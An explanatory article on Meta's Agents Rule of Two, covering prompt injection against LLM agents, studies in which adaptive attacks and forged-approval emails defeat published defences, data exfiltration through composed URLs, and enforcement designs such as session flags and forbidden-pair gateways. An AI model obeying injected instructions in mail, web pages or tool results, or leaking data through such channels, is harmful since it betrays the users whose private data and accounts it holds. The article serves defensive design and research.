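# The Rule of Two and human checkpoints for LLM agents

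## What danger is the Rule of Two meant to contain?

The Agents Rule of Two, which Meta published on 31 October 2025, is a security guideline for AI agents built on large language models. It limits which capabilities a developer may combine in one agent before a person, or some other reliable check, has to supervise what the agent does. The guideline exists because of one kind of attack, prompt injection, which nobody can yet reliably prevent.

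### An email assistant reads a hostile message

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, meaning functions that search a mailbox, fetch a web page, run a program or send a message. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and gives its arguments. Ordinary software around the model, not the model itself, reads the call, runs the function and returns the result. The model then continues, possibly with another tool call, until it gives a final answer.

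The model's only input at each step is the text in its context window, which includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own earlier output and the results of its tool calls.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) illustrates the danger with a hypothetical agent named Email-Bot, which reads new messages, searches the existing inbox for context and sends replies. Suppose the owner asks it to summarize the morning's mail. Email-Bot calls the tool that fetches unread messages, and the software copies their text into the context window. One message is spam that tells the assistant to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction, it calls the search tool and then the sending tool. The software runs both calls because they are valid and Email-Bot has permission to use those tools. The attacker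 needs only the owner's email address and doesn't have to break into any system.

Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker leaves text where the model will read it instead of talking to the model directly. Email is only one route. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs and a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling the system to approve him for interview. The user is usually the victim of an indirect injection, unlike in jailbreaking, where the user tries to get the model to break its maker's rules.

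### Why a model does not keep orders apart from documents

David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way developers can fully mitigate SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a badly written site passes them to its database, which runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never interprets the text as a command. David C argues that language models have no place for such a fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that operation treats instructions differently from data.

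Developers use markers to separate system instructions, user messages and tool outputs in the context window, and they train the model to give these different levels of authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these labels as useful engineering practice but states that they "do not create a hard security boundary".

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how weak role labels are. They took passages of ordinary web text, wrapped each one in every role's label in turn, and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Because the words were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on the activations. They then applied it to a short conversation in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Passages in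 the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning when correctly labelled. They scored 83% with all labels removed and 85% when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as the user's, so the score depended almost entirely on the style of the text.

The same measure also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about roles to 70% where it found the most. That is a correlation, but another experiment by Ye and colleagues gives stronger evidence of causation. They reworded attacks that imitated a model's reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the imitated style, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

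### Filters and fixed rules

Probabilistic defences lower the chance that an injection succeeds. Examples include filters that classify incoming text as hostile or harmless, and training that teaches a model to refuse orders found in tool results. Both depend on a model's judgement of text that the attacker wrote. Deterministic enforcement uses ordinary code to apply a fixed rule to every call. For example, the code around Email-Bot could reject any message to an address outside the owner's contacts, however persuasive the spam was.

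In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues against relying on filters. He notes that vendors advertise products that catch 95% of attacks, which in web security "is very much a failing grade". If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent twenty emails would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, at almost no cost.

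David C concludes that designers should focus more on deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do, and less on keeping hostile text away from the model. He also repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista, that when a model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. This is a strict form of least privilege, the security principle that each part of a system should have only the access its task requires. For example, an assistant that reads mail from strangers would get only the tools its owner would give a stranger.

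Meta claims that the Rule of Two "deterministically" reduces the severity of the risk. An agent that follows the rule may be just as vulnerable to prompt injection as any other, but an attacker can do less with it.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The case for such a rule would be weaker if filters and training worked well, and many published evaluations suggested that they did. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They objected that earlier evaluations mostly replayed a fixed list of known attack strings or ran generic search methods with little compute, whereas a real attacker studies the defence and adapts to it.

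The twelve defences, some of them aimed at jailbreaks and the rest at prompt injection, fell into four families:

- prompting, which marks or repeats the trusted text so that the model keeps to the user's task
- training the model on examples of attacks
- filtering, where a separate detector screens what goes in or comes out
- secret knowledge, where the defence runs a hidden test that an injection should disturb

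The researchers attacked these defenses in a loop. In each round, a proposer generated candidate attacks, the defended system responded, and each attempt was scored by how close it came to succeeding. The next round built on the best candidates. Depending on the experiment, the proposer was a gradient calculation, a model being trained with reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts, or a person.

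The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Spotlighting, a prompting method that marks which text the model should trust, had let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks, but the search got past it more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The search evaded three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39% when the underlying model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

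The choice of underlying model also mattered. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time depending on the defence, and 75% of the time with no defence. The newer model was harder to attack but still not safe. The fixed attacks scored 0% against it throughout, so testing with only those attacks would have made it look immune.

The human part of the study was an open competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because a scenario counted as beaten if any participant succeeded. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. Most single submissions failed. Against MELON, one of the secret-knowledge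 defences, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any model, but participants still beat it because they could keep trying.

Nasr and colleagues favoured the attackers by setting no tight limit on computing power. In attacks on detectors, they also let the search use the detector's confidence score, which an outsider may not have. They warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, since the benchmarks differed. Their results do show that a low attack success rate on a fixed test is little evidence of security against a determined opponent. They still recommend detectors as a limited layer against unsophisticated attacks. The models they tested date from 2025, and the later discussion of automated reviewers covers attack rates on their successors.

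The study excluded designs in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside text, because attacks on them were certain to fail in most of its scenarios. Hostile text that arrives after the plan is complete cannot add a step to it. The researchers caution that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness.

### An argument that better models will not be enough

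*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that much of the problem would remain even if models learned to recognize orders that do not come from the user. Its example is an email that requests a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The sentence about approval contains no order for a filter to catch, and the right action depends on whether it is true. An agent will refuse legitimate refunds if it ignores every such claim and pay fraudsters if it accepts them all.

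They state this as a small theorem. Suppose two situations look identical to the agent, but in one the claim is true and the action is appropriate, while in the other an attacker has made the claim up. Because the agent sees the same thing in both, it acts with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and wrongly blocks the honest request with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more, whatever the agent's policy.

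The proof is sound, but it applies only where two such indistinguishable situations exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say it does not prove they exist in every deployment. A trusted check, such as a cryptographic signature, a search of the company's records or a question to the user, can distinguish the two situations, and then the theorem no longer applies. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that an adversary can "always construct a context under which a blocked flow appears legitimate". They support it with an informal argument that attackers can invent an open-ended range of contexts, while each means of verification covers only some of them.

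In their experiments, an attacking model wrote emails to an assistant whose user had asked only for reading and summarizing. It revised each email using feedback, up to fifteen times in each of three parallel runs. In 96.7% of 150 scenarios, the assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, sent a message that nobody had authorized. Unrevised emails succeeded 0.67% of the time. The most successful emails contained no override commands and relied on forged evidence that the user had already agreed. The same emails, without further revision, worked on other companies' models between 63.3% and 92.6% of the time. The assistant had standing instructions to send directly whenever sending was appropriate and not to ask the user first. This probably raised all of these figures, because it ruled out one of the checks that would have shown whether the user had agreed.

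### The two ancestors of the rule

Meta names two sources for its rule. The older one, Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, is a guideline for programmers on the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser and is unrelated to language models. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates it to 2019. Under the guideline, any piece of code should combine no more than two of the following: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. Nearly everything a browser receives from the internet counts as untrustworthy. An unsafe language is one like C or C++, in which a programming mistake can let a malformed file corrupt the computer's memory and give control to whoever made the file. High privilege covers, among other things, any process that can do whatever the user can do.

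The Rule of Two is based on the assumption that programmers will keep making mistakes. Chromium cites a Microsoft study in which about 70% of the vulnerabilities fixed each year were memory-safety problems, and reports that as of March 2019 only about 5 of its own 130 public critical bugs were not obviously of that kind. Since nobody can find all such bugs in advance, the rule is meant to keep hostile files from reaching bugs in code that has broad access to the machine. Programmers can rewrite the code in a safe language such as Rust, confine it to a sandbox (a process stripped of most privileges), or verify cryptographically that the input comes from a trusted source. The security team will generally refuse a new feature that handles untrusted input in an unsafe language without a sandbox. The listed exceptions cover particular well-tested components and do not include a user's click of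 approval. Chromium also acknowledges that some of its older code still breaks the rule.

The rule has to be adjusted for agents, because a browser programmer can swap C++ for Rust but nobody can supply a language model that is safe in the corresponding sense. An agent developer can change only the inputs and the privileges. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* likewise require programmers to assume that an attacker who controls any input to a model controls all of its output. They also forbid using a model to clean up untrusted data.

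The Rule of Two also draws on Willison's "lethal trifecta" of June 2025, the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could leak the data. He warns that an attacker can easily steal a user's data through an agent with all three. He advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination entirely, which is difficult because ordinary functions can send data out. For example, loading an image or clicking a link can send out stolen text contained in its web address. A single connector can also supply all three elements. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector for agents, which could read public issues that anyone may file, access private code repositories, and publish proposed changes where outsiders could see them.

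The trifecta covers only data theft, but a hostile email can make an assistant delete its owner's files or accept a fraudulent invoice without sending private data anywhere. Meta's version closes much of that gap by widening the third element, external communication, to include changing state. In *New prompt injection papers*, published two days after Meta's rule, Willison (2025) welcomed the change and conceded that his trifecta had left out "even nastier risks". Nasr and colleagues, whose paper he had read the same weekend, hoped that harsher testing would lead to reliable defences. Willison did not expect any soon, and in the meantime he considered Meta's rule the best practical advice available.

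## What does the Rule of Two require?

Meta words the rule as a limit that will one day lapse. It applies "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". Until then, an agent must have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- Property A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- Property B: it can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
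- Property C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Three yes-or-no properties give eight combinations, and the rule restricts only the one in which the agent has all three. An agent has a property if it can do what the property describes, even if its user never asks it to. In the earlier example, the owner asked Email-Bot only for a summary, but the bot had property C because its developer had connected a sending tool, which the attacker could use.

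When a request needs all three properties and the agent can't complete it by starting a new session, Meta says the agent should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval "or another reliable means of validation". Meta doesn't define "reliable". For current uses, it prefers conventional software guardrails and human approvals, and it is still researching whether oversight agents (models that check other models) could approve actions instead of humans.

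The condition for lifting the rule is demanding because both detection and refusal must become reliable. In June 2026, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, still described research on injection as maturing and offered the limit as an interim mitigation. The Forum recommends the limit less strongly than Meta does, saying it "may be beneficial" for higher-risk uses. Its version also keeps the lethal trifecta's narrower third element, which covers only external communication.

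### Sessions and configurations

A session is one run of the agent with one context window. Starting a new session helps because hostile text can influence the model only while it is in that window. For example, an agent might read public web pages in one session and have access to a company's payroll system in the next. The new context window doesn't contain the web pages, so they no longer give the agent property A.

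This works only if nothing carries the hostile text into the next session. A summary from the first session, or a memory file that the agent keeps between runs, may repeat an attacker's instructions. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can keep acting on corrupt information in its memory long after the original source has disappeared. One commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, wrote that any state an agent changes after reading untrustworthy input becomes untrustworthy input too.

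A configuration is the pair of properties that a developer allows an agent, written [AB], [AC] or [BC]. It applies to a session, not to a product. The same assistant could run as [AB] when summarizing mail from strangers and as [BC] when updating a calendar from its owner's typed request. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that run on Kubernetes (software for managing programs across many machines), likewise recommends setting an agent's powers task by task. Meta also permits some configuration changes within a session.

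### Is a customer database trustworthy?

In the diagram that accompanies the rule, which Willison reproduced, Meta ties property A to "externally authored data". The test is therefore who could have written the text, wherever it is now stored. *Twin Agent* (2026), which proposes splitting an agent into one part that reads untrusted material and another that acts, counts system prompts, trusted task specifications, verified facts about the environment and trusted tool descriptions as trusted, and retrieved documents, web content, tool outputs and user-submitted bug reports as untrusted. Tool outputs are on the untrusted list because even a company's own tool can return text written by outsiders, as when a tool that searches a mailbox returns messages from strangers.

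Company records are a harder case. In the Hacker News discussion, a user called wj asked whether a business should trust the data in its CRM, the database of its customers and its dealings with them. Willison replied that anything an attacker might be able to add data to is untrusted, so a form that lets outsiders add entries makes the CRM untrusted. wj accepted this in theory but pointed out that any CRM that has ever stored an email would then be untrusted, even though it may be the data source the business trusts most. The only alternative wj saw was to use new data traced to an entirely internal origin.

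Willison's answer follows from the definition, because one malicious line in a notes field is enough to inject instructions. A developer may still be able to avoid property A by showing the agent only fields that outsiders can't put text in, such as an invoice total that the company's own software calculates.

The user's message can also count as untrustworthy. The developer of a personal assistant can normally trust the user's requests, because the user is the person an attack would hurt. But if a customer-service agent can look up other people's accounts, its developer cannot trust what the user asks it to do.

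Another commenter went further and suggested counting the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as untrusted input, because nobody knows everything that was in the training data. Every agent would then have property A, and developers could add either B or C, but not both. Meta's definition covers what an agent processes while it runs, so it doesn't include a model that someone sabotaged during training.

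### What makes a system sensitive

In Meta's diagram, property B includes private user data, company secrets, production settings (settings for the live systems that customers or staff depend on), source code and "other sensitive data". A reader could easily conclude that B is about secrets. Willison at first objected that an agent without access to private systems or sensitive data could still do damage by changing things.

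Mick Ayzenberg, a Meta security researcher who co-wrote the rule, answered Willison on Hacker News. As Willison quotes the reply, B covers access to any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, "but not with any systems that matter" for its user's security. Ayzenberg's examples are an agent in a tight sandbox and one isolated from production.

This greatly affects what [AC] permits. Suppose an agent reads suggestions from the public and edits a company's website in response. Nothing on the site is secret, so on the narrow reading the agent is [AC] and may run unsupervised. On Ayzenberg's reading it has all three properties, because customers rely on the site and a hijacked agent could replace the bank details on its payment page. On that reading, an [AC] agent may write only where nothing important is at stake, such as to a disposable test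 copy of the site. The clarification closes a gap in the rule but leaves the developer to judge which systems matter.

An agent using a browser that is logged in to the user's accounts has property B even when the task doesn't involve those accounts, because whoever controls the browser can act as the user. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a "logged out mode" in which the agent works without the user's credentials. Willison called this mode "very smart" and said he similarly lets coding agents operate a browser that has none of his logins.

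### Is loading a web page communication?

In the diagram, property C covers overwriting or changing state through write actions and sending data to an attacker through web requests or tool calls. Deleting a file or sending an email qualifies. Fetching a web page can also qualify, even though it looks more like reading, because the requested address can carry stolen text.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how an attacker can use a hostile page to get the model to request an address on the attacker's site with private data added at the end, such as the user's email address or a document's title. The attacker then reads the data in the server's log. The user may not notice, because loading an embedded image or a link preview sends the same kind of request. So an agent that can fetch an address it composes has property C. If the fetched page may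 be hostile, the same tool also gives the agent property A.

Restricting the agent to well-known sites only partly fixes the problem, since many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere and an attacker can route a request through one of them. OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address already appears in an index of the public web, which a separate crawler compiles without access to any user's conversations. An address that was public independently of the conversation is much less likely to contain the user's secrets. The agent may load an indexed address automatically. Otherwise, OpenAI either has the agent try another site or warns the user before anything opens. The check doesn't make the page trustworthy, so property A remains. OpenAI applies the same mechanism to searches in Deep Research, its agent for compiling reports, because search queries can also carry private text.

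Meta's definition doesn't make clear whether an agent changes state when it writes notes for itself. A security researcher who annotated Meta's post guessed that "change state" doesn't include the agent's internal state, but thought that including it would be crucial for agents that keep a persistent scratch pad. The cautious course is to count a note as a change of state whenever a later session with greater powers will read it. Otherwise a hostile email could lead an [AB] session to save an instruction that a [BC] session later obeys.

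### Email-Bot in each configuration

The attack on Email-Bot has three steps. A spam message enters the context window, the hijacked model collects private mail from the inbox, and the model sends that mail to the attacker. Each configuration stops the attack at a different step.

As a [BC] agent, Email-Bot processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, as Meta suggests. The spam never enters the context window, so the attack fails at its first step. But the software has to sort the messages before the model reads any of them. The researcher who annotated Meta's post called this the "BIG problem" because spam and private mail arrive in the same inbox. Sorting by sender also fails if an attacker has taken over a friend's account.

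As an [AC] agent, Email-Bot may read anything and send messages, but it has no access to sensitive data or systems. In Meta's example, it runs in a test environment for training. Spam can still hijack the model, but the second step of the attack yields no sensitive data. On Ayzenberg's reading of B, the bot also can't use the owner's real account, because a message in the owner's name could deceive its recipients. Under these limits, the bot is of little use as a personal email assistant. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a milder version of this control, which limits how much of the inbox the agent can reach. That reduces the possible loss, but the agent still has property B unless the accessible part contains nothing private.

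As an [AB] agent, Email-Bot reads the spam and can search the whole inbox, so the first two steps may succeed. The third fails because the software lets the bot send new messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has approved the draft. Meta also mentions an attack in which the hijacked bot sends phishing (fraudulent) messages to the owner's friends. The list of trusted recipients would stop the theft but not the phishing, because the friends are likely to be on it. A person who read the draft might catch both.

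Meta gives the label [AB] to a bot whose messages a person checks, even though the sending tool is still connected. One could equally call it a supervised agent with all three properties, which is the case the exception covers. Under either description, the software holds the message until someone decides whether to send it. Human checkpoints therefore appear in the permitted configurations as well as in the exception.

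### Meta's three example designs

Meta describes three further hypothetical agents, each with a different property under control.

The first is a public-facing travel assistant in the [AB] configuration. It searches the web for current information about destinations and uses the customer's private details to make bookings. Meta requires a person to confirm any action, such as making a reservation or paying a deposit, and lets the agent request only web addresses that trusted sources have returned, not ones it has constructed. The second restriction closes the channel that OpenAI describes by limiting the arguments the agent may pass to its browsing tool, so the developer doesn't have to remove the tool.

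A research assistant that operates a web browser gets the [AC] configuration. It has to fill in forms, send many requests to arbitrary addresses and revise its plan based on what comes back. Limiting its reading or its requests would defeat its purpose, so Meta restricts property B. The browser runs in a sandbox without preloaded session data, so no website recognizes it as the user. The agent also gets little private information beyond the user's initial prompt, and the developer tells the user how that data might be shared. Anything the user types into the prompt could still leak. No person approves individual actions, so safety depends on how little private data and account access the agent has.

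Meta's last example, the "High-Velocity Internal Coder", is a [BC] agent. It writes and runs code across an organization's internal infrastructure and can access and change some production systems. Developers want it to work at scale with few human interventions, so Meta controls what it reads. Software filters every data source by author-lineage, a record of who wrote each item, before the text reaches the context window. When the filter excludes something harmless, a person can review the item and admit it. That decision is an endorsement because the person judges a piece of data, whereas the travel customer judges an action.

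This filter may be the hardest of Meta's controls to build. The researcher who annotated the post doubted that it would work for code, because most commits (recorded changes to a project) are unsigned. Without a cryptographic signature, the author's name on a commit is only text that someone entered. Even an accurate filter would block public documentation, customers' bug reports and much of the open-source code that programmers consult, unless a person endorsed each item.

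### What "deterministically reduced" claims

Meta's claim is about how much damage a successful attack can do, not how often attacks succeed. Let *p* be the probability that an injection takes control of the model, and let *L* be the greatest loss a hijacked model could cause using only the calls that the surrounding software will run. The expected loss from an attack is then at most *p* × *L*. Filters and training aim to reduce *p*, whereas the Rule of Two aims to reduce *L*, which limits the loss even if *p* is 1 and the attacker dictates every tool call.

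The [BC] Email-Bot instead relies on a sender check, which prevents hijacking by keeping the attacker's text out. If hostile text gets past the check, nothing in that configuration limits the damage.

The argument doesn't depend on which model the developer uses. If the developer switches to one that is easier to trick, *p* may rise but *L* stays the same. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the model as an untrusted component and draws an "action boundary" around the interfaces through which an agent reaches protected resources, such as files, commands, network connections and stored state. It requires the security argument for what happens at that boundary to hold across models.

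Two conditions have to hold. The developer must classify the properties correctly, since an agent labelled [AB] that can quietly load images from any address also has property C, and *L* then includes the whole inbox. The controls must also sit outside the model, because an attacker's text may cause the model to disregard an instruction in the system prompt. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* matches each property to such a control on Kubernetes. Tool authorization determines which content the agent can read, access rights and the placement of passwords and keys determine which sensitive systems it can reach, and network rules determine where it can send data.

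Human approval meets the second condition only in part. Ordinary code can guarantee that a payment waits for a person's answer, but not that the answer is right. When a design relies on approval, as the travel assistant does, the remaining risk depends on the person. Even when both conditions hold, *L* is seldom zero. Ayzenberg described the rule on Hacker News as a "minimum bar" for preventing the most serious effects of injection, and he did not claim that meeting it makes an agent secure enough.

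### What Willison thought it added

The lethal trifecta had been Willison's most successful attempt, over several years, to explain prompt injection clearly to developers. In his view, Meta's version added changes of state, and he advised great caution with any change that untrustworthy input can trigger.

Willison made a smaller claim for the rule when a Hacker News commenter asked what Meta had added to taint tracking, in which software labels untrustworthy data and everything derived from it. The commenter considered taint tracking combined with the trifecta more general and more practical. It had been available since at least April 2025, when Willison wrote about CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system of this kind. Willison replied that the rule was a step forward "purely as a communication tool to help people understand the problem".

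## How can software enforce the rule during a session?

The simplest way to enforce the rule is a static check. Before the agent starts, software identifies which of properties A, B and C each connected tool adds, and refuses to run the agent unsupervised if the tools together add all three. The check runs once, and its result doesn't depend on what the model does later. It is strict because it counts every connected tool, even those the current task doesn't need.

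A dynamic check runs before every tool call and uses what has entered the context window so far. The agent may have tools for all three properties, and the software intervenes only when a call would complete the dangerous combination of them.

Meta defines its rule by what an agent "can" do, which fits the static check. But Meta also lets an agent change configuration during a session, which requires software to track the session.

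### Add-ons that are harmless one at a time

A static check has to cover the whole set of tools, because tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens among skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users install to extend an agent. They downloaded 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and used text patterns to detect which of eight capabilities each skill had, such as reading files, using credentials or sending data over the network. They also listed ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data, which together are enough to steal a document.

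Checked individually, 869 skills had a forbidden combination and the other 651 passed. Those 651 skills form 211,575 possible pairs, and in 22.25% of the pairs, the two skills together had a forbidden combination.

Most of these alarms were false, because the text patterns match any mention of a capability, even a line of documentation saying that no API key is needed. Wang and colleagues sampled 200 alarms, had two language models judge each one, and had a person make the final decision. After weighting for how common each combination was, they estimated that 18.2% of the alarms were real risks, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. One pair can raise several alarms, and if those tend to be right or wrong together, about 4% of all pairs are risky. The uncertainty is larger than the interval indicates, because only one person audited the alarms and saw the models' verdicts before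 deciding.

To test what models do with such capabilities, the researchers also asked them outright to download a script and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine trials and Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine, while Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight and refused once. With six models from other companies, the researchers kept the request fixed and changed only the installed skills. Those models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed and in 11 of 18 with a risky pair of skills, so the installed skills determined what an agent could reach but didn't make the model more willing to misuse it.

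Wang and colleagues propose running the check whenever a user installs a skill. Software compares the capabilities of the installed set with and without the new skill, and warns the user or blocks the installation if the new skill completes a forbidden combination. The comparison took less than a millisecond on their collection. Some agents discover tools while they are running, which a check at the start would miss. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) therefore calls for a privileged admission step that classifies each new tool before the agent may use it.

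### Two flags that only a fresh context clears

Meta omits the details of switching configurations "for brevity" and advises readers to focus on interrupting the path from A through B to C. The following check is based on that advice, but Meta has not published it.

Every tool needs labels showing which of properties A, B and C it adds to a session. The software around the model keeps two flags for each session, one for untrusted content and one for sensitive access.

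1. At the start, both flags are clear, unless the context already contains untrusted text or private data, such as a saved profile of the user.
2. When the model proposes a call, the software looks up the tool's labels. If the tool touches anything sensitive, the software sets the sensitive flag immediately.
3. If the call has property C and both flags are set, the software holds it. Otherwise the call runs.
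4. If the result may contain outsiders' text, the software sets the untrusted flag before it copies the result into the context window.

Once set, a flag stays set for the rest of the session, and only a fresh context clears it. Deleting a hostile page from the context window wouldn't be enough, because the model may already have repeated the page's instructions in its own notes.

The timing of steps 2 and 4 matters. The software must set the sensitive flag before it decides on a call, because a single call can both reach a sensitive system and change it. For example, a hijacked agent might change a setting on a live production system. The software can set the untrusted flag after the result arrives, because text that hasn't arrived can't have influenced the call.

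| Untrusted flag | Sensitive flag | Call without property C | Call with property C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | Runs | Runs |
| Set | Clear | Runs | Runs, as in [AC] |
| Clear | Set | Runs | Runs, as in [BC] |
| Set | Set | Runs, as in [AB] | Held |

The order in which the flags are set doesn't matter. Meta writes the path as A, then B, then C, but a private document already in the context when a hostile page arrives is just as exposed as one the agent opens afterwards.

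Suppose Email-Bot's owner asks it to email a confidential price list from his files to a customer named Dana, check the courier's website for delays, and answer any reply Dana has sent. The sending tool has property B as well as C because it uses the owner's account.

| Call | Labels | Flags set at the decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the owner's price list | B | Sensitive | Runs |
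| 2. Email the list to Dana | B, C | Sensitive | Runs |
| 3. Fetch the courier's status page | A, C | Sensitive | Runs, and the result sets the untrusted flag |
| 4. Read the new mail | A, B | Both | Runs |
| 5. Search the inbox for Dana's last order | A, B | Both | Runs |
| 6. Send Dana a reply | B, C | Both | Held |

A static check would have required supervision for the whole session because the bot's tools give it all three properties. The dynamic check interrupts only the sixth call. It would do so even if every message were harmless, because the untrusted flag is set whenever an outsider could have written some of the text. If the bot had read the mail first, the software would have held calls 2 and 3 as well, so a developer can reduce interruptions by having the agent send what it can before it reads anything from outside.

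### Switching from the web to internal data

In Meta's example of a safe configuration change, the agent starts in [AC] and uses the internet. It then makes a one-way switch to internal systems, and the software disables communication.

The two flags produce this behaviour without an extra rule. Suppose an agent is comparing competitors' prices with its own company's. While it searches the web and fills in forms, the untrusted flag is set and the sensitive flag is clear, so its requests run. When it opens the company's sales figures, the software sets the sensitive flag too, and from then on holds every call with property C. The agent can still read and write its answer for the user, but it can't return to the web in the same session without supervision.

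Software that only counted the properties used so far would forbid the switch, because the agent has already used A and C, and opening the sales figures would add B. But the agent sent all of its web requests before any private data was in the context, so none of them could have carried that data out.

The switch is safe only if all communication stops. During the web phase, a hijacked model might have started a background program that uploads new files every hour, so the software has to cut off running processes as well as new tool calls. The agent's final answer can also leak data if the application automatically loads images in it, so the application should show the answer as plain text or treat loading an image as a call with property C.

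### Forbidden pairs of actions

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, built and tested a related check. A gateway outside the model assigns every tool to an action type, such as reading or sending externally, and records which types the agent has used in the session. The developer lists pairs of types that may not occur in the same session, such as reading confidential documents and sending messages outside the company, and the gateway blocks whichever comes second. The developer can also forbid longer ordered sequences, such as reading a document, writing its contents somewhere else and then sending them to an internal recipient.

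Unlike the two flags, this gateway doesn't record whether outsiders' text has entered the session, so it refuses a forbidden pair even when every input is trusted. Because the order within a pair doesn't matter, it would also refuse Meta's one-way switch if the developer classed web requests as external sending. The user can allow a forbidden pair by declaring before the session starts that the task needs both types. An email assistant that has to read and answer mail would often need that exemption, and would then lose the protection of blocking that pair.

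Muruaga proves that the gateway prevents every prohibited outcome if the list contains, for each outcome, at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. Both actions would have to run for the outcome to occur, but the gateway refuses the second. The proof assumes that the gateway decides calls one at a time. Otherwise, two agents working in parallel could each get a call approved before the gateway had recorded the other's.

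The proof also assumes that the list of forbidden combinations is complete. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of injected tool calls, the full list reduced the success rate of 544 data-stealing attacks from 100% to 0%, but with one pair missing, the rate was 39.9%. Another 510 attacks aimed to do direct harm, and 60.4% of these succeeded even with the full list, because they needed only one permitted action and the list forbids only combinations.

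To get results that didn't depend on how well a model resists injection, Muruaga also inserted the attacker's tool call directly into AgentDojo sessions after the agent's first legitimate call, as if the attacker had taken full control. Attacks that sent data or money out succeeded between 75% and 100% of the time without the gateway, depending on the type of task, and never succeeded with it. Success rates fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as adding false calendar entries. Most of the reduction in these two categories came from a separate check that compares each action with the task the user declared.

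The gateway also stopped some legitimate work. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 combinations of a task and an attack, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions.

Muruaga also simulated a check closer to the sensitive flag alone. It records the most sensitive data a session has read and blocks flows from it to the outside. On InjecAgent, the check let through 1.7% of the data-stealing attacks. This suggests that even a crude record of the session can stop most such attacks, though the simulation did not test the untrusted flag or the two flags together. All of these results come from one researcher's tests on synthetic benchmarks, and the inserted attacks did not adapt when the gateway refused them.

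### Sub-agents and later sessions

An agent often delegates part of a job to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own context window. If the sub-agent started with a clean record, a hijacked agent could read a confidential file and have the sub-agent send it. Muruaga's gateway prevents this by carrying the record of actions along the chain of delegation. It also limits the sub-agent to what both its parent and its own role permit. If *R*, *A* and *D* are the resources, action types and classes of data that each allows, and *X* is its set of forbidden pairs, the sub-agent receives

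(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

Each delegation can therefore only remove permissions or add prohibitions. In 99 test scenarios with chains of two to eight delegations, the gateway allowed or refused every action as intended.

The system doesn't carry its record from one session to the next. One of Muruaga's 23 adaptive attacks read data in one session and sent it in another. It succeeded, and the paper lists this as a known limitation. The two flags would fail in the same way if every new session started with both clear, regardless of which saved summaries or files it then opened.

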